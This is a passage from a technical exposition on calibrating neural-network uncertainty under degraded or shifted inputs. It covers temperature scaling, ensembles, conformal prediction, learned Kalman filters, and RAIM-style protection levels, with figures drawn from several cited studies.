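where y is the true value. Nobody tells the network the correct σ². For a single example, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. If the error is 3, a variance of 9 gives a loss of 3.2, a variance of 1 gives 9, and a variance of 100 gives 4.7. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance for inputs like those on which it made large errors in training.

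If all the lidar readings in a network's training data come from dry days, the network has no examples that link rain to error. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, note that networks with the common ReLU activation extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training range, where the variance output has had no training. The predicted variance might therefore rise, stay level or fall in the rain.

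### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the 0.94 in the ship example becomes 0.74. The answers stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose T using labelled data kept out of training, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability of the right answer shrinks.

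The trouble is that one temperature has to serve every input. Take a classifier with two possible answers, whose logits typically differ by 4.4 on clean images and by 3.5 on blurred ones:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| Blurred | 60% | 97% | 85% | 60% |

An engineer who fits the temperature T on clean images gets 2, which calibrates the classifier exactly on those images but leaves it 25 points overconfident on blurred ones. A temperature of 8.6 would correct its confidence on the blurred images but make it far too cautious on clean ones. The blur has reduced the accuracy much more than the difference between the logits, and the temperature-scaling formula has no term to account for this mismatch.

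### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what was probably the first large comparison of confidence methods on data that differed from the training data. They trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on increasingly degraded versions. For images, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities each to the test images of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They also tested text and advertising records. A network used the advertising records to predict clicks, and they degraded these records by replacing entries with random ones.

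Besides plain softmax and temperature scaling, the comparison included dropout, which averages a network's results over many runs with random parts switched off in each; ensembles of ten networks trained from different random starting points; and stochastic variational inference, which replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) for four of the methods. The first figure in each pair is the median over the corrupted versions, and the second is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

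| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean data was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted data. Temperature scaling helped on images. Its median calibration on CIFAR-10 looks quite good, but the upper quartile shows that it was still badly overconfident on the worst corruptions. Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the improvement. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come from size alone.

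The results in the advertising column are a reason not to generalise from images. Temperature scaling did worse there than no adjustment, and ensembles were no better calibrated than a plain network. The random entries in those records are arguably closer to a garbled cargo manifest than a blurred photograph is. The ranking of methods also changed on handwritten digits, where variational inference did best, although it was hard to get working on larger problems.

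Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Real changes of scanner, stain and place

The 2019 corruptions were artificial, and the networks were small by present standards. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice. The mammograms in one task came from a different scanner, and the tissue slides in another were stained differently. Other tasks involved new locations, new populations, or a change from photographs to other kinds of picture.

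The clearest improvement came from foundation models, networks already trained on a very large, general collection of images. Classifiers fine-tuned from these models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, regardless of the calibration method. In a further test, the improvement came from the earlier training rather than the size of the models. Foundation models did not eliminate miscalibration, since calibration after fine-tuning still helped.

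For single models, the best remedy was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for calibration. Adding about a tenth as many textures as there were calibration images was usually enough. Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra pictures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, and it worked even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Special training losses made no consistent difference once a model was calibrated after training.

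On several tasks, the methods that did best on shifted images were noticeably worse on familiar ones, as the example with T = 8.6 would suggest. An overseer who mostly sees good inputs would then get too many low scores and might well start to ignore them.

### Calibrating on corrupted data

If clean calibration data give the wrong temperature for blurred images, an obvious remedy is to calibrate on blurred images too. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, developed a version that chooses the temperature to suit the incoming data:

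- Set aside 5,000 labelled images and make five more copies of the set, pixelated at increasing intensity.
- Fit a separate temperature to each of the six sets.
- When a batch of new images arrives, compute the classifier's average confidence on it. This needs no labels, and about 100 images are enough.
- Find the set on which the classifier had the closest average confidence, and use the temperature for that set.

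Pixelated images can stand in for images degraded in other ways if two batches with the same average confidence need about the same correction, as they do for many corruptions. On black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, which it had not seen in training or calibration, a plain classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.223. A temperature fitted to clean photographs reduced the ECE to 0.161. A temperature fitted to pixelated photographs, chosen to match the classifier's average confidence on the sketches, reduced it to 0.107.

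The method fails when a degradation reduces accuracy but leaves confidence high, as seems to have happened in some tests on pictures of household objects. When a classifier went from artistic pictures to clip art, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.281 with both the clean temperature and the matched one. The two temperatures also gave identical errors for two other changes from artistic pictures, which suggests that the matching procedure selected the clean temperature each time. Apparently the classifier's confidence hardly dropped, so the procedure treated the new pictures as clean. The classifier's training had included unlabelled pictures of the new kind, which may have kept its confidence up. Over all 12 changes in that collection, the matched temperature was slightly worse than the clean one, with an average ECE of 0.143 against 0.139.

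Another problem is that if fog covers half the photographs in a batch, the batch's average confidence leads to an intermediate temperature that is wrong for both halves. Salvador and colleagues also tried fitting a single temperature to all six sets together. This avoids the matching step and gave a better average ECE on the household objects, 0.125, but calibration on lightly corrupted images was worse than with ordinary temperature scaling.

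A simpler approach is to apply random distortions to the calibration images. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how closely these distortions resemble the shift that later occurs. Engineers can easily simulate blur and noise, but an old or forged input may have no visible flaws to imitate.

### Giving the calibrator a measure of input quality

A system can measure input quality separately, rather than infer it from the classifier's confidence, and pass the result to the calibrator. This is closer to how an engineer sets R.

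Density-aware calibration measures how unusual an image is by comparing its internal features with those of its nearest neighbours among known images, then adjusts the temperature for that image alone. It could therefore handle a batch in which only half the images are foggy. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, it helped considerably on mammograms, made little difference on several tasks, and worsened calibration on tissue slides when combined with certain other methods. How unusual an image is doesn't reliably indicate its quality, since a good image can be unusual, and this measure may also miss forgeries that look ordinary.

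Missing data are easier to measure because the system can count the gaps. Many systems fill a gap with the average value and then treat the case as complete. *Data Quality*, an Ulm University research page, warns that this often makes AI systems overconfident.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model decides from several declared facts whether a shipping container can pass without inspection, and the weight is missing. With the average weight filled in, the model gives "pass" a probability of 0.95. But in past records, one in five such containers was unusually heavy, and for a heavy one the model would give only 0.40. Averaging over the possible weights gives

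0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

So the model should report 0.84, and the extra 0.11 came from treating a guess as a measurement.

Kubillus and Obermeier (2026) argue in *Missing Something?* that current methods leave out the uncertainty due to missing values in the case at hand, and they propose a way to include it in the confidence score. In tests against competing methods on four datasets, theirs improved calibration, coped with different proportions of missing data and did not reduce accuracy. They expect this to help people rely on AI appropriately, which is plausible, though better calibration alone doesn't show that people will make better decisions.

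*Could Collecting Missing Values During Inference Change the Prediction* considers whether a missing value is worth collecting, a related question that an overseer might ask. It defines hard confidence as the probability that the prediction would stay the same if the missing data were collected. For the container above, hard confidence is 0.8, because the answer would change if the container were heavy. For another container, the model might give "pass" a probability of 0.70 at a normal weight and 0.60 if heavy. The averaged probability is only 0.68, but hard confidence is 1 because weighing that container could not change the decision. The paper also introduces a calibration error for hard confidence and a way to estimate hard confidence without retraining the model.

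None of these methods can help if an earlier stage has filled the gap without marking it. Wrong values cause the same problem and may be more common than gaps. Ulm University puts the share of incorrect values in companies' customer databases at around 30% on average. People may also leave values out for a reason. If owners of heavy containers tend to leave the weight blank, heavy containers might account for half of the blank declarations instead of a fifth. The correct probability would then be 0.68, but a method that relied on past records would still give 0.84.

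### Ensembles

An ensemble does not measure the input either, but it adds information that a single network lacks, which is whether several networks agree. For classification, the ensemble averages the members' softmax probabilities. If one member gives "tanker" 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the result is 0.6. For regression, the combined variance is

σ² = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

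Suppose five networks in an ensemble each predict a variance of 1. If their means are all 10, the ensemble's total variance is also 1. If their means are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance of those means adds 2, so the reported uncertainty triples to 3 even though each network still predicts a variance of 1.

On the shifted images in the 2025 study, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks under every calibration strategy. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging. Calibrating the ensemble after averaging was often better on familiar data but worse on shifted data. The texture pictures that helped single models often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence when the members disagree, and the pictures then lower it too much.

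Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. The members usually have the same structure and training data, and differ only in their random starting points and the order of the training examples, so their errors are not independent. If five networks all misread a smudged name in the same way, they will agree on the wrong ship. Lawal and colleagues explain that beyond the training range, each network extends its own trend, and the ensemble signals a problem only if those trends happen to differ. The problem has occurred in practice, when ensemble members did not disagree enough on corrupted advertising records to improve calibration. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times the computation of one.

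### Conformal prediction

The methods so far adjust a confidence score and hope that it will match the accuracy. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead, though only under a condition that poor inputs can easily break. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. In the simplest version, for a model that estimates a number:

- Split the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the first.
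- Run the model on the calibration set and record the size of each error.
- Sort the errors and choose the one at the required rank. For 95% coverage with 99 errors, it is the 95th smallest. Call it q.
- For each new input, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The error is therefore no larger than q in 95 cases out of 100, and in those cases the interval contains the true value. This guarantee holds for both good and terrible models, but a terrible model's intervals are much wider.

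The condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint probability. It can fail without an obvious change in conditions. Lawal and colleagues estimated the remaining life of aircraft engines from many readings per engine. When they split each engine's readings between the training and calibration sets, the calibration errors came out too small because the model had already trained on data from those engines. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when they kept each engine's readings in one set.

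The coverage guarantee is also only an average over all inputs. If one image in ten is blurred, the intervals could contain the true value for 97.8% of the sharp images and only 70% of the blurred ones, and overall coverage would still be 95%. Some versions of the method vary the interval's width with the input, for example by dividing each error by the model's own estimate of uncertainty. This helps if the estimate responds to blur, but the guarantee holds even if it doesn't.

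### Weighted and adaptive versions

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows the new inputs to have a different distribution from the old ones. Each calibration case gets a weight:

w(x) = (how common x is in the new data) / (how common x is in the old data)

The method then gives more weight to cases that resemble the new data when it sets q. In practice, engineers estimate these weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no new labels.

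The new case also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinitely large. Suppose 99 calibration cases each have a weight of 1. The interval is finite only if they make up at least 95% of the total weight, so the new case can have a weight of at most 5.2. Above that, the interval is infinite, which is equivalent to giving no answer. Uneven weights have a similar effect, because a few calibration cases then carry most of the weight. If ten cases have a weight of 10 and ninety have a weight of 0.1, the hundred cases are worth only about 12 equally weighted ones.

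Reweighting the old cases corrects for a change in which inputs arrive, as long as a given input still means the same thing. In a hot summer, a power plant's temperature readings are higher than usual, but a reading of 35 °C still means the true temperature is 35 °C. Once a failing sensor has drifted, however, the same reading corresponds to a different true value, and reweighting cannot correct that. Many input problems in a decision chain are of this kind.

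Adaptive conformal prediction, from Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, responds to actual mistakes. After each outcome, it adjusts the error rate α_t that it uses to set the next interval:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − miss_t)

Here α is the target error rate, miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when there is one miss for every 19 successes, a miss rate of 5%. The method doesn't need to identify what went wrong, so it can cope with a drifting sensor, but it does need the true values soon after each prediction. It also controls only the long-run miss rate, so misses may cluster just after the sensor fails. If the true value becomes known only after an armed boarding, the adjustment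 comes too late to inform the decision to board.

### How the methods did as the shift increased

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of testing, using 95% intervals throughout. At the first level, the test data came from the same conditions as the training data. At the second, a soft shift, the test data mostly overlapped with the training data but were concentrated at one end of the range, such as high temperatures at a power plant. At the third, a hard shift, the test data for five datasets fell entirely outside the training range, with concrete older than any in the training set, for example. For the other two datasets, the meaning of the readings changed. The engine data included a new type of fault, and the air-quality sensor data went from autumn into winter.

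The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value, averaged over the datasets. The Gaussian process in the third row is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get farther from its training data.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Basic conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Conformal with a Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
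| Weighted conformal, where it answered | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Without a shift, all of these methods met the 95% coverage target. Under soft shift, the averages seem tolerable, but most methods' coverage in the worst subgroup was another 0.05 to 0.10 lower. Under hard shift, none of the 11 methods that always give an interval came near the target. Their rankings by overall interval quality did not differ detectably, though with only seven datasets a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Tuning the models on the old data gave no consistent benefit under hard shift.

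One dataset shows why conformal calibration could not help. Models trained on buildings with at most 25% glazing had to predict the heating needs of buildings with 40%. Models based on decision trees give the same answer for everything beyond their training range, so one conformal method predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value it had learned for 25% glazing, when the actual average was 25.4. Its margin of error came from buildings on which the model had been right, and only 4% of its intervals contained the true value.

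The Gaussian process did better because its intervals widened, but on average they covered two-thirds of the full range of possible values. In one setting, a Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value for a ship's engine, but they were twice as wide as that range, so an overseer would learn nothing from them. The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but their widths correlated fairly well with the errors (median 0.65). An overseer could have used the widths to decide which cases to check first, but not to judge how large the errors might be.

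Weighted conformal prediction kept its coverage high mainly by declining to answer, which it did on 85% of cases under hard shift and 98% of cases on the five datasets outside the training range. Declining is sensible when the old data contain no comparable cases, but someone else then has to make the decision. The few answers it gave were not always safe. On the concrete data, it answered 3% of cases, about eight per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. Under soft shift, it also declined often when the calibration set was small. Giving it the exact weights did not reduce this, so the cause was a lack of comparable cases, not an error in estimating the weights.

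The air-quality sensor is the closest of the seven to a degrading input. It stood beside a certified analyser on a road in an Italian city. Using data from before December 2004, the models learned to convert its readings into carbon monoxide levels. Winter weather and the ageing of the sensor then changed how the readings related to those levels. The new readings still looked normal, because at most 1.6% on any one input were outside the earlier range. In one run, a conformal method's monthly coverage from December to March was between 86% and 93%, while the Gaussian process's was between 69% and 74%. Both had been at 93% or more on data held back from the earlier months.

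Weighted conformal prediction gave answers for about a third of the winter cases, and these covered the true value 95% of the time, but its coverage guarantee did not apply. It also could not have detected the change in the sensor, because no check can do that from the readings alone. Detecting the change requires true values from another source, here the certified analyser. Lawal and colleagues leave open how few of these values an adaptive method would need to restore coverage.

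## Do the fusion checks work on neural models?

Only a comparison with the certified analyser could reveal that the air-quality sensor had changed. Sensor fusion makes such comparisons at every step, checking a reading against a prediction or one sensor against another, so engineers have tried to use its checks on neural networks. How well this works depends largely on the network's output. A network that outputs positions can take the place of a sensor in a Kalman filter, but if it outputs a label or a steering command, there is little for the checks to compare.

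### What the checks assume

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) compares a reading with a prediction, so it needs a model that predicts the next reading. Comparing sensors with each other requires more readings than unknowns. Either way, an engineer needs a rough figure for the noise, because a difference of 3 km may be alarming for one sensor and routine for another. The engineer also has to know how the errors are related, or the system may count the same evidence twice.

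| What the checks need | Detector that feeds a tracker | Classifier | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of the next reading | Yes, from a motion model | Only that the label should stay the same | No |
| More readings than unknowns | Yes, if another sensor covers the same object | Only if another source also gives a label | Not in the output |
| Roughly known noise | Partly | Only a confidence score, which may fail on degraded inputs | Usually not |
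| Known dependence between errors | Rarely | Rarely | No |

A detector is a network that locates objects in an image. A tracker can predict where a car will be a tenth of a second later, so NIS makes sense for a detector, but the noise is harder to estimate. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) explains that camera-based detectors generally locate objects well from side to side but poorly in depth, while radar is more accurate in distance and noisier sideways. A detector's errors can also persist. If low sun hides part of a ship, the detector may place it 5 metres too far left in every frame, and NIS soon stops showing such a constant offset.

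The main problem with a classifier is that its errors depend on one another. Suppose a classifier gives "cargo ship" a probability of 0.7 in each of 20 video frames. If a tracker multiplies the odds as though the frames were independent, the combined odds are more than 20 million to one. But if the same patch of glare affects every frame, all 20 may provide little more evidence than a single frame.

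An end-to-end driving network takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path or a control command. Mehrfard and colleagues call this approach the least verifiable because that is its only output. Engineers can still run the ordinary checks on the network's sensors, but those checks can't detect a bad inference from good data.

### KalmanNet and the missing covariance

Some researchers have put a neural network inside the filter. The best-known design is KalmanNet, which Guy Revach and colleagues published in 2022. It keeps the cycle of prediction and correction, but a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, computes the gain K. The network takes four differences as input, such as the difference between the latest reading and the prediction, and is trained to minimize the squared error of the estimate. KalmanNet doesn't need the noise covariances Q and R, but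 it also doesn't compute a covariance for its estimate.

The gain alone cannot replace the covariance. With a predicted variance of 4 and a measurement noise variance (R) of 1, the gain is 0.8 and the variance after the correction is 0.8. With a predicted variance of 400 and R = 100, the gain is still 0.8, but the variance after the correction is 80. An overseer who received only KalmanNet's estimates could not tell these cases apart. Engineers could not compute NIS or NEES (the normalised estimation error squared) either, because both need a covariance.

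Later versions restore the covariance in different ways. One method calculates it from the learned gain and the known measurement model. For a single quantity measured directly, the variance is the gain K times the measurement noise variance R, if the gain is optimal. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, point out that this method requires the measurements to determine the whole state, which rules out a tracker that infers speed from positions. Bayesian KalmanNet runs the network many times with random parts switched off and takes the covariance from the spread of the estimates.

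Recursive KalmanNet uses a formula that holds for any gain, good or bad. For a single quantity with F = 1, it is

P_new = (1 − K)² P_old + [(1 − K)² Q + K² R]

The filter computes the first term, and a second network learns the part in square brackets, using essentially the same loss as networks that predict their own variance. In the earlier example of a radar in the rain, with K = 0.8 and Q = 3.2, the computed term is only 0.03, while the learned part should rise from 0.77 to 10.37 when the rain starts. Nearly all the reported uncertainty therefore comes from the second network, and that estimate will be right in the rain only if training has prepared the network for rain.

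### Learned covariances on real roads

An earlier evaluation on automotive radar data found that KalmanNet was less accurate than a rule-based filter and produced unstable tracks. Mehrfard and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, therefore developed AM-KNet. It has separate network modules for radar, lidar and camera, and it computes its covariance much as Recursive KalmanNet does. One variant adds "context modulation", in which another network adjusts the filter to the type of object, its motion and its position relative to the car.

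The tests used two public collections of driving data, View-of-Delft and nuScenes. The table shows the percentage of position results that fell within a range expected to contain 90% of them. Two of the filters are rule-based. OAFuser estimates its noise levels from its innovations as it runs, and the other is an unscented Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear motion.

| Filter | View-of-Delft, NEES | View-of-Delft, NIS | nuScenes, NEES | nuScenes, NIS |
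|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no context modulation | 77.0 | 59.8 | 55.8 | 63.9 |
| AM-KNet with context modulation | 59.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| OAFuser | 33.3 | 79.4 | 33.5 | 48.3 |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 45.3 | 75.3 | 37.0 | 54.2 |

The learned filters did better on NEES, the test that uses true positions, though none reached 90%. The paper's text attributes the 77.0% to AM-KNet, but its results table labels that row as the base network, so it is unclear how much the new design contributed. A trained filter beat the two rule-based filters, but Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune those intensively to the data, and careful tuning might narrow the gap.

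Some methods reported too much uncertainty and others too little. Mehrfard and colleagues left out the largest 5% of NEES values before averaging, so a consistent filter would average 1.68. On View-of-Delft, the learned filters averaged 1.37 and 0.84, so they tended to report too much uncertainty. OAFuser averaged 107 and the unscented filter 249, so both were extremely overconfident. On nuScenes, the learned filters' median was below 0.5 but their average was above 4. They were too cautious most of the time and badly overconfident in a minority of cases, which an overseer could easily miss.

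On View-of-Delft, OAFuser had the best position score on NIS but the worst on NEES. This may be because it sets its noise levels from the innovations, which brings NIS closer to its expected value even if the readings share an error. Only NIS is available in the field, so an engineer relying on it there would have picked the wrong filter.

The data were also easier than real traffic. On View-of-Delft, the researchers imitated a detector by using the true outlines of objects to select each object's lidar and radar points. In nuScenes, the camera-based object positions did come from a neural detector, and the scores were mostly lower, though nuScenes also differs in its sensors and recording rate.

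### Keeping the filter's own covariance

Unscented KalmanNet keeps the covariance calculation of an unscented Kalman filter and adds two networks that adjust it. One network sets Q and R at every step, keeping each variance between 0.1 and 50 times the engineer's baseline. The other adds a limited correction ΔK to the gain, which increases the covariance by ΔK S ΔKᵀ. For example, if the predicted variance is 4 and R = 1, then S is 5, and lowering the gain from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.3² × 5 = 0.45 to the variance, raising it to 1.25. The training loss penalises both the errors and any mismatch between the errors and the covariance.

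Ko and Shafieezadeh tested it on 11 indoor drone flights, each time training on ten and testing on the one left out. Regions that should have contained the true state 95% of the time did so 91.2% of the time. The figure was 53.9% for Bayesian KalmanNet and 2.8% for an ordinary unscented filter with fixed noise levels.

The ordinary filter was at a disadvantage because it counted the same evidence twice. It predicted the drone's motion from measured accelerations, and it treated a velocity computed by adding up those same accelerations as an independent measurement. The learned filter could compensate for this because it had trained on ten similar flights. A new drone or a failing sensor would be a harder test.

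Their simulated radar test is more relevant to degraded inputs. They gave a tenth of the radar returns large errors in distance and bearing, like those that occur when reflections from different parts of a target interfere. The table gives the typical position error in metres.

| Method | Clean returns | Corrupted returns |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone | 52 | 355 |
| KalmanNet | 53 | 355 |
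| Bayesian KalmanNet | 53 | 355 |
| Ordinary unscented filter | 90 | 115 |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74 | 93 |

KalmanNet had in effect learned to repeat the radar readings, including the corrupted ones. It beat both unscented filters on clean returns, so a test on clean data alone would have favoured the filter most vulnerable to bad data.

A network can also have a smaller role, as in *Neural Aided Adaptive Innovation-Based Invariant Kalman Filter*, where Diker and Klein (2026) use one only to estimate an underwater vehicle's process noise Q from its recent inertial readings. They trained the network on simulated recordings because the true process noise in real ones is unknown. They blend its estimate with one based on the innovations. The filter still computes P and S, so engineers can run the usual checks. They report smaller position errors than existing methods on real recordings, although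 that does not show that the covariance is right.

Adjusting Q alone is risky when a sensor degrades. In the rain example with R stuck at 1, the estimate of Q from the innovations would rise from 3.2 to 12.8. Used on its own, that estimate would raise the gain from 0.8 to about 0.93, so the filter would give the degraded radar even more weight. The network's share of the blend might limit this effect, but only R describes the degraded sensor.

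### Whether a fault test survives the learning

*Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether NIS can still detect faults after a network has changed the filter. In an ordinary filter that measures one quantity directly, the gain lies between 0 and 1, and every reading reduces the variance. A network that outputs the gain isn't limited to that range, so a reading can increase the variance. With a predicted variance of 1 and R = 1, the variance after a reading is 1 − 2K + 2K², where K is the gain, so a gain of 1.5 would raise it to 2.5.

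Their network corrects two other quantities. One is C, the covariance between the state and the measurement, and the other is L, the square root of the measurement noise covariance. The filter then computes

S = Cᵀ P⁻¹ C + L Lᵀ

K = C S⁻¹

P, C and S then form a valid joint covariance of the state and measurement, whatever the network outputs. Kim and colleagues prove that a reading never increases the reported uncertainty and that, for a single quantity, it cannot move the estimate by more than √NIS times the prediction's reported standard deviation. If a gate rejects readings with NIS above 3.84, no accepted reading can move that estimate by more than 1.96 standard deviations. The proofs do not guarantee that P matches the actual errors, and a contradictory reading still does not make the filter less confident.

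The fault test used 1,500 simulated runs of a vehicle that measured its distance and bearing to three beacons. After the first five steps, each step had a 10% chance of a fault that shifted all three bearings by the same angle. The filters skipped any reading whose NIS was above the 99% threshold.

| Filter | Faulty readings rejected | Good readings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 94% | 2.5% |
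| Ordinary extended Kalman filter, tuned | 84% | 3.8% |
| Filter with a learned gain correction | 81% | 8.3% |

Learning the gain directly made the fault test worse than no learning. With the same network, leaving C out of the formula for S also gave worse results than the ordinary filter, catching only 69% of the faults and rejecting 6.8% of the good readings. This is good evidence that the structure of the filter matters. However, the faults were large, at 9 to 11 times the normal bearing noise, and every filter had the correct equations for the vehicle's motion and its sensors.

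### RAIM and protection levels

NIS depends on a motion model. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which aircraft use for satellite navigation, relies on spare measurements instead. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites for a fix. RAIM uses any additional satellites to check the result.

For a simpler example with one unknown, suppose four stations measure a ship's position along a channel. Each has a typical error of 1 km, and their measurements are 10, 10, 10 and 14 km.

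- **Residual test.** The best estimate is the average, 11 km. The residuals (the readings minus the estimate) are −1, −1, −1 and 3, and their squares add up to 12. Noise alone would push that sum above 11.3 only 1% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.
- **Exclusion.** The system drops the reading with the largest residual and tests the others again. They agree on 10 km.
- **Protection level.** A fault may be present even when the test passes. An error of 7.2 km in one of the four readings has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and it would move the average by 1.8 km. The system adds 1.6 km for ordinary noise, also at the 1 in 1,000 level, which gives a protection level of 3.4 km.
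- **Alert limit.** This is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. If it is 5 km, the crew can use the position. If it is 3 km, the system marks the position as unavailable, even though the position may well be accurate.

With only two stations, the test could detect a conflict but not identify the bad reading, and with one station it would have nothing to compare. Similarly, a satellite receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty satellite.

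In this example, the covariance accounts only for the 1.6 km of ordinary noise. The protection level also allows for an undetected fault, so it is closer to what an overseer needs. It also leads directly to a decision, because the overseer can compare it with an alert limit set in advance.

RAIM was designed for open skies, where faults are rare and usually affect one satellite. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that buildings block and reflect signals, so several can be wrong at once. Removing the reading with the largest residual may then remove a good one. The paper's system for road vehicles therefore also considers faults in pairs of satellites and in whole constellations, such as all the GPS satellites.

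In two road tests, the error never exceeded a valid protection level, though it once reached 96% of one. A bound based on the covariance alone had no measurable margin, because the covariance missed slowly changing errors in the satellite ranges. Successive errors were also strongly related, so Hu and colleagues treat the tests as a consistency check, not as proof of the very small probabilities claimed for the method. When a late check finds a bad reading, the system removes it and continues to navigate but marks the current protection level as unavailable, a feature that would be useful in any decision chain.

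### Runway corners in place of satellites

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAIM to a landing aircraft with a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, such as its four corners, and gives a pixel position and an uncertainty for each. Other software then calculates the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation) that best fits those points. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, so there are two spare measurements.

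For each direction, the protection level is

PL = g λ + k σ

Here σ is the typical error from ordinary noise, and k is a multiplier for the chosen risk. λ is the size of the fault, in units of the noise, that the residual test could still miss. The slope g is how far a fault moves the estimate for each unit of residual it leaves. The method finds the error direction with the highest slope for each corner, then uses the worst corner. Bruvik and colleagues allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 for both false alarms and dangerous errors, and assume that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault. This makes k about 4.6 and λ about 7.

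For a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 km long, with errors of about 1 pixel, the calculated protection level along the flight path was more than 700 metres at a distance of 2 km. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, it fell below 140 metres, and the protection levels were about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. Using thirty points instead of four also reduced the protection level along the flight path, from over 400 metres to under 26 metres at 1 km.

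Protection levels grow in proportion to the pixel noise the network reports. If haze doubles the pixel errors and the network reports this, the protection level doubles and the system may correctly mark the position as unavailable. If the network still reports the old uncertainty, the protection level stays the same. The residual test might detect the mismatch, but two spare measurements give it little data.

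These results show how the method would perform if its assumptions held. Bruvik and colleagues used Gaussian pixel noise and did not run a neural network. The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is also an assumption, because nobody has long records for neural networks like those for satellites. Bruvik and colleagues leave real runway images and the exclusion of faulty points to future work.

The method can produce a valid protection level only if the assumed fault rate for each corner is below about 1 in 800. It can cover only one faulty corner of the four at a time, so the risk allowance has to cover the chance that two or more fail at once. If each corner failed 1% of the time, that chance would be about 6 in 10,000, nearly 60 times the whole allowance, and no valid protection level would exist.

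The method also assumes that the corners fail independently. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners will fit together and the residuals will be small. The calculated position will be wrong by the distance between the runways, and a protection level that allows for one bad corner won't cover that error. A satellite fix or a map check could help catch it, but more points on the same wrong runway would not.

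Fusion checks have been tested on real images with older vision software, which matches small image features and does not use a neural network. Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, used recordings of five drone flights. The usual bound of three standard deviations should contain 99.7% of errors, but in one direction it contained only 22% to 54%, depending on the flight. A RAIM-style protection level contained about 95% on four flights and 85% on the fifth, where the map itself seems to have had errors.

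That is a large improvement, but it falls short of the near-certainty that aviation requires. Li and Waslander note that often more than 10% of visual measurements are wrong, whereas two satellites rarely fail together. Their software removes outliers until the residual test passes and then assumes that at most one bad feature remains.

### Evidential deep learning

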